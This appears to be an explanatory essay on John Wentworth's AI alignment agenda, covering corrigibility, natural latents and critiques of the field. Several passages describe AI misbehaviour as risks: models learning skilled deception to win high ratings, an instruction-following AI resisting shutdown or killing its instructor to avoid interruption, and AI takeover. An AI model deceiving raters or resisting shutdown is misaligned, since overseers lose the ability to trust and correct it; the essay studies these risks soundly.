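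|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Behaviours that people rate highly form two separate clusters, one honest and one deceptive | Collect highly rated behaviours and check whether any lie in between |
| Yudkowsky | Highly intelligent agents have a consistent way of dealing with the agents they build | Observe such agents building others |
| Wentworth and Lorell | The subproblems that arise in solving problems are largely independent of one another | Examine how problems divide up in many fields |

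Christiano imagines a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner could admit it, tidy up without a word, make a feeble attempt to hide it, or buy a replica and lie elaborately. The owner likes honesty best but will rate the perfect cover-up higher, because nothing seems wrong. A feeble attempt gets caught and rated badly, so the highly rated behaviors form two separate clusters, honest service and skilled deception. If the owner is less vigilant and never looks in the bin, even a feeble cover-up earns a good rating, and the clusters may merge.

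Yudkowsky hopes for a simple core of corrigibility that would be the same for aliens building an AI, or for an AI building another AI while knowing it might make mistakes. Wentworth considers this the most dangerous account to test because he doubts that the pattern appears much in humans, so a test would probably require an AI well beyond human ability.

Wentworth and Lorell start from how people divide a plan into parts. Whoever solves one part must not spoil the others and must allow for the many ways they might turn out. Sharing information also helps, in case someone working on another part needs it. A solver who works like this already behaves much like a corrigible AI. This is the easiest of the three patterns to study now, because engineers and programmers divide up problems every day.

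The evidence from people is mixed. In a later exchange with Byrnes, Wentworth acknowledged that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another participant noted that people still give some weight to their wider aims. Someone who needs to buy food may set a reminder, but will not consider vomiting to become hungrier and buy more.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues against this whole family of ideas. A corrigible AI must not manipulate people, but he knows no principled way to distinguish manipulation from good advice, since even a true fact can change what someone wants. He thinks people draw the line using a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's real choices have no outside causes. Avoiding side effects does not help, in his view, because good advice and manipulation both change a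 person's goals. Christiano's clusters have the same problem. A cleaner who admits breaking the vase, and then persuades the owner that it was ugly anyway, has hidden nothing but may still have manipulated the owner. One commenter answered that humans could make these judgments case by case and get a future they liked. That may be good enough in practice, but it does not provide a simple pattern that an AI could learn.

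### "Do what I mean"

Wentworth also asks readers to work out, as an exercise, what must be true of the world for "do what I mean" to make sense as a target. One commenter suggested that the AI would need to model the speaker's beliefs and desires, and correct the model whenever the speaker objected. The speaker must also have meant something definite. One could test this by giving many people the same instruction and checking whether they fill its gaps the same way. They would probably agree that a request to light a candle excludes burning down the house, but disagree about what a request to make the company a success involves.

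*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* adds a step in which the AI checks before acting, like a good employee who is sure the boss needs a holiday but asks before clearing the calendar. Such an AI has to learn what people mean by their words, but not what they value deep down, so nobody has to settle ethics first. This approach still has serious risks, according to the post. An AI that pursued its first instruction to an extreme might kill the person who gave the instruction so that they couldn't interrupt, and an AI that wanted to obey all future instructions would have a reason to resist shutdown.

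Another commenter thought the most sensible target was the common-sense reading of an AI's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. This would align the AI to a message rather than a person. Someone replied that this was basically "do what I mean", and the commenter added that the prompt could also specify how corrigible the AI should be. But a common-sense reading requires people to already agree on what an instruction means. If Byrnes is right about manipulation, an instruction not to manipulate anyone has no settled meaning in the cases where it matters most.

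## How is this meant to tell researchers what to work on?

Wentworth gives his advice on choosing research in companion posts to the essay. *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, from December 2024, explains why he thinks most researchers choose the wrong problems. In the research plan he updates around the end of each year, he describes how he and Lorell choose theirs.

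### Under the streetlight

Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are tractable, whether or not humanity must solve them to survive. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks most of the field now works this way. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hoping that alignment would settle on shared methods and speed up, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

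Wentworth blames this partly on selection. Easy problems produce visible results sooner, and those results attract money and newcomers, so a field can fill up with easy work even if nobody avoids hard problems on purpose. He also blames flinching, which he illustrates with a researcher called Carol, who turns to a hard problem, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier one within seconds. He thinks it is useless to argue with people who flinch, because they will replace each refuted excuse with another. He would rather recruit different people, with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts tend to immediately see places to start.

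One commenter replied that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince them that their projects were doomed. Wentworth answered that people usually claim only that their research is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, and seldom that it will solve alignment. He said they have not done the hard work of making it fit a solution whose details they don't know.

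The flinching theory is hard to test, since any defence of a project can count as another excuse. It is also little help in judging whether a given project is useful. For example, the experiments on o3 used a current model and ordinary coding tasks, yet they addressed a problem raised by Wentworth's own definition: how to tell apart two goals that produce the same behaviour. Another commenter, who mostly sided with Wentworth, thought the field would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting together, but not before AGI arrived.

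### Robust bottlenecks

Wentworth's own work is also part of a solution whose details nobody knows. He deals with this by looking for robust bottlenecks, which are subproblems that block many different plans. Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, gives the example of someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. They could not have known which design would work, but for any design they would have needed to build prototypes quickly, see the electric fields inside them, and find out which variables to control when a strange result appeared. Wentworth argues that a subproblem that blocks many of the plans people have thought of will probably also block plans they haven't thought of, including the one they end up having to use. This works only if the plans they have thought of are reasonably varied, and someone who already thinks in terms of abstraction may keep inventing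 plans that need a theory of abstraction.

Wentworth chose natural abstraction as his bottleneck. It is the study of which concepts many different minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. He describes three very different approaches to alignment that are all held up by unsolved problems in this area.

Wentworth's preferred route is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers would learn to read an AI's concepts, find one that would be a good target, and rewrite the AI's internal goal to point at it, which he calls retargeting the search. At present, they usually pick a unit to study, such as a single neuron, and find that it represents several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because they choose the units instead of discovering which ones the network uses. They would also need a precise account of the human concept that the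 AI's concept is supposed to match.

A second route is a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in. A first step might be a mathematical test that finds self-copying things, such as bacteria, in a physics simulation. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a copy. The third route is to get better at philosophy. Someone who sincerely says they love something that makes them miserable will train an AI to supply more of it, and more feedback won't help if they never notice their mistake. Wentworth guesses that 60 to 80% of philosophy is finding precise versions of intuitive concepts, which a theory of abstraction should make easier.

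The 2025 essay fits this method because each pattern Wentworth cannot yet specify is a candidate problem: what makes something a subproblem, what a goal about latent variables refers to, which inferred quantity in the brain is "values". An experiment in the 2023 plan shows how one of these gaps leads back to abstraction. He took equations that model how *E. coli* steers and searched them for a simple probabilistic model that the bacterium might be using. The answer was extremely unstable because the equations did not constrain the model enough. He concluded that a test based on how well a goal-seeking program compresses a system leaves out constraints that people's intuitions rely on. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's model must correspond to real things around it, and defining "correspond" requires a theory of abstraction.

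### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell have made the most progress on the gap between ontologies. Their main tool is the natural latent, a quantity that meets the two conditions in Wentworth's correspondence theorem, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts of the data are independent given the quantity, and redundancy means that each part alone determines the quantity.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and divides the results into two halves. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, so mediation holds. The two halves also give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy holds approximately. For a fair coin, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.02. A single flip would reveal very little about the bias, so whether redundancy holds depends on how the data is divided.

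One half of the flips can only give the bias approximately, so people have to round it, and how finely they round involves a trade-off. If they round to the nearest tenth, biases of 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5, and extra heads in one half are still evidence of extra heads in the other. Finer rounding weakens that link but makes the rounded value harder to recover from one half.

The 2025 theorem by Wentworth and Lorell assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the data into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. It also assumes that each agent has a latent variable that fully accounts for the connection between the parts. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

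The proof is short. Bob's latent must capture everything the two halves have in common. If Alice can recover her latent from either half alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, Bob could use the raw results of either half as his latent. Alice's guarantee covers both cases only if each half determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

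A worked example shows how much small errors in the conditions weaken the guarantee. Someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

This is encouraging if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, because the AI's concepts, however alien, must contain the information in any natural latent that the person uses. But an AI that predicts people much better than people do would break the first assumption. And although the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it doesn't give a method for finding it.

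Human values may not be a natural latent. If they were, you could learn a person's values from either their thirties or their fifties, and nothing else would connect the two decades. But habits, memories and friendships also connect them, so a quantity that met both conditions would have to include much more than values.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold and lists what they leave open. In a gas, chaotic collisions soon leave only the energy, the number of particles and the volume useful for prediction. The theory can identify such variables, but it explains little about the laws that relate them or how minds represent them. He and Lorell are now looking for the next foothold and don't yet know what it will be. One approach is to keep studying physical systems, and the other is to train different networks on real-world data, look for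 representations that recur, and work back to the structure of the world.

### Objections to the agenda

One critic of the postmortem argued that physicists make progress because they can use experiments to correct their theories, and cited string theory as an example of what happens when they can't. Wentworth answers that natural abstractions should appear in ordinary physical systems, so researchers can test the theory there long before anyone builds an AGI. He and Lorell consider a solid object that one simulation represents as linked particles and another as a grid of cells that light up where the object is. A good theory should identify the same object in both. He also compares alignment to building a mile-high tower in 1600, when the quickest approach would have been to study materials and structures and leave the tower itself until near the end.

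Their attempts to put the theory into practice support the critic's view. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three to four months on an image editor that was supposed to change natural latents inside an image-generating network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. It worked badly, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, which had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. They could run tests, but they couldn't work out from a failed test which part of the theory to fix.

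Progress also looks slow by their own estimates. In 2024 they thought they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. A reader of the 2025 update, who had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, saw little sign that they had. The reader accused them of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a charge Francis Bacon had made against Aristotle's followers, and of lumping together particular objects and general categories such as "tree". Another commenter thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy.

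Nate Soares, who had independently developed the same hope while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Wentworth oversold his mathematics. After long discussions, he found that one central theorem held only for infinitely many variables. He objected that it therefore didn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases. The objection largely doesn't apply to natural latents, since they work with finite data.

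They do not answer another of Soares's doubts. He expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design and training will determine which ones it uses. The theorem shows that Bob's latent contains enough information to compute Alice's, but not that Bob thinks in her terms or could have a goal stated in them. The reader of the 2025 update raised a similar problem for "love" and "humour", which may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones.

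Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge. Children learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar representations. But the networks learn mostly from text and pictures that people produced, so they may share concepts because they share human data. Wentworth prefers to study image generators partly because text is already a human description of the world. Using images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people also choose what to photograph. Networks trained on measurements that nobody had selected for human interest would be a better test.

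Critics also doubt that anyone could retarget an AI's search. One argued that values are spread so messily through a mind that replacing them would be about as hard as writing a new mind. But another commenter pointed out that people can plan for goals they don't hold almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning ability is fairly separate from goals. Still, planning for such a goal for ten minutes is much easier than keeping it through years of learning.

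A different definition of the problem would make some of these difficulties matter less. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent AI agents, avoid a takeover by them, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. The AIs need not fully share human values, since they could be safe because they don't want to seize power or because people have limited what they can do. A researcher who accepts this definition has reason to study how models behave when they think nobody is watching, how to restrict them, and how to get honest work out of them. Much of this work can begin with current models. It would not need a complete theory of human values, though it might still need a way to tell what an AI's own concepts of honesty and seizing power include.

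### What AI can take over

In the 2025 update, Wentworth accepts that if AGI is close, researchers will have to hand some of their work to AI. He still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from work that only looks plausible. *The Plan − 2023 Version* illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. A better expert would not help much, because the client doesn't understand what they are asking for. Wentworth adds that training a model on human ratings makes the problem worse, because it rewards the model for hiding problems from its raters.

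In 2023 Wentworth wrote that he would change his strategy in a major way only if AGI seemed about 18 to 24 months away. At the end of 2024 his best guess was that the excitement about reasoning models such as o1 was overblown, and if so, he expected an AI winter within about a year. No winter came, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had already accepted in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026) that AI could solve major problems, but they argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

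AI can therefore probably take over more of the mathematics than Wentworth expected in 2024, including proofs about natural latents. A proof checker can confirm that such a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by "values". Wentworth's argument is most convincing about judging the definitions. Even there, an AI could help its human client understand the problem sooner by finding counterexamples to a bad definition.
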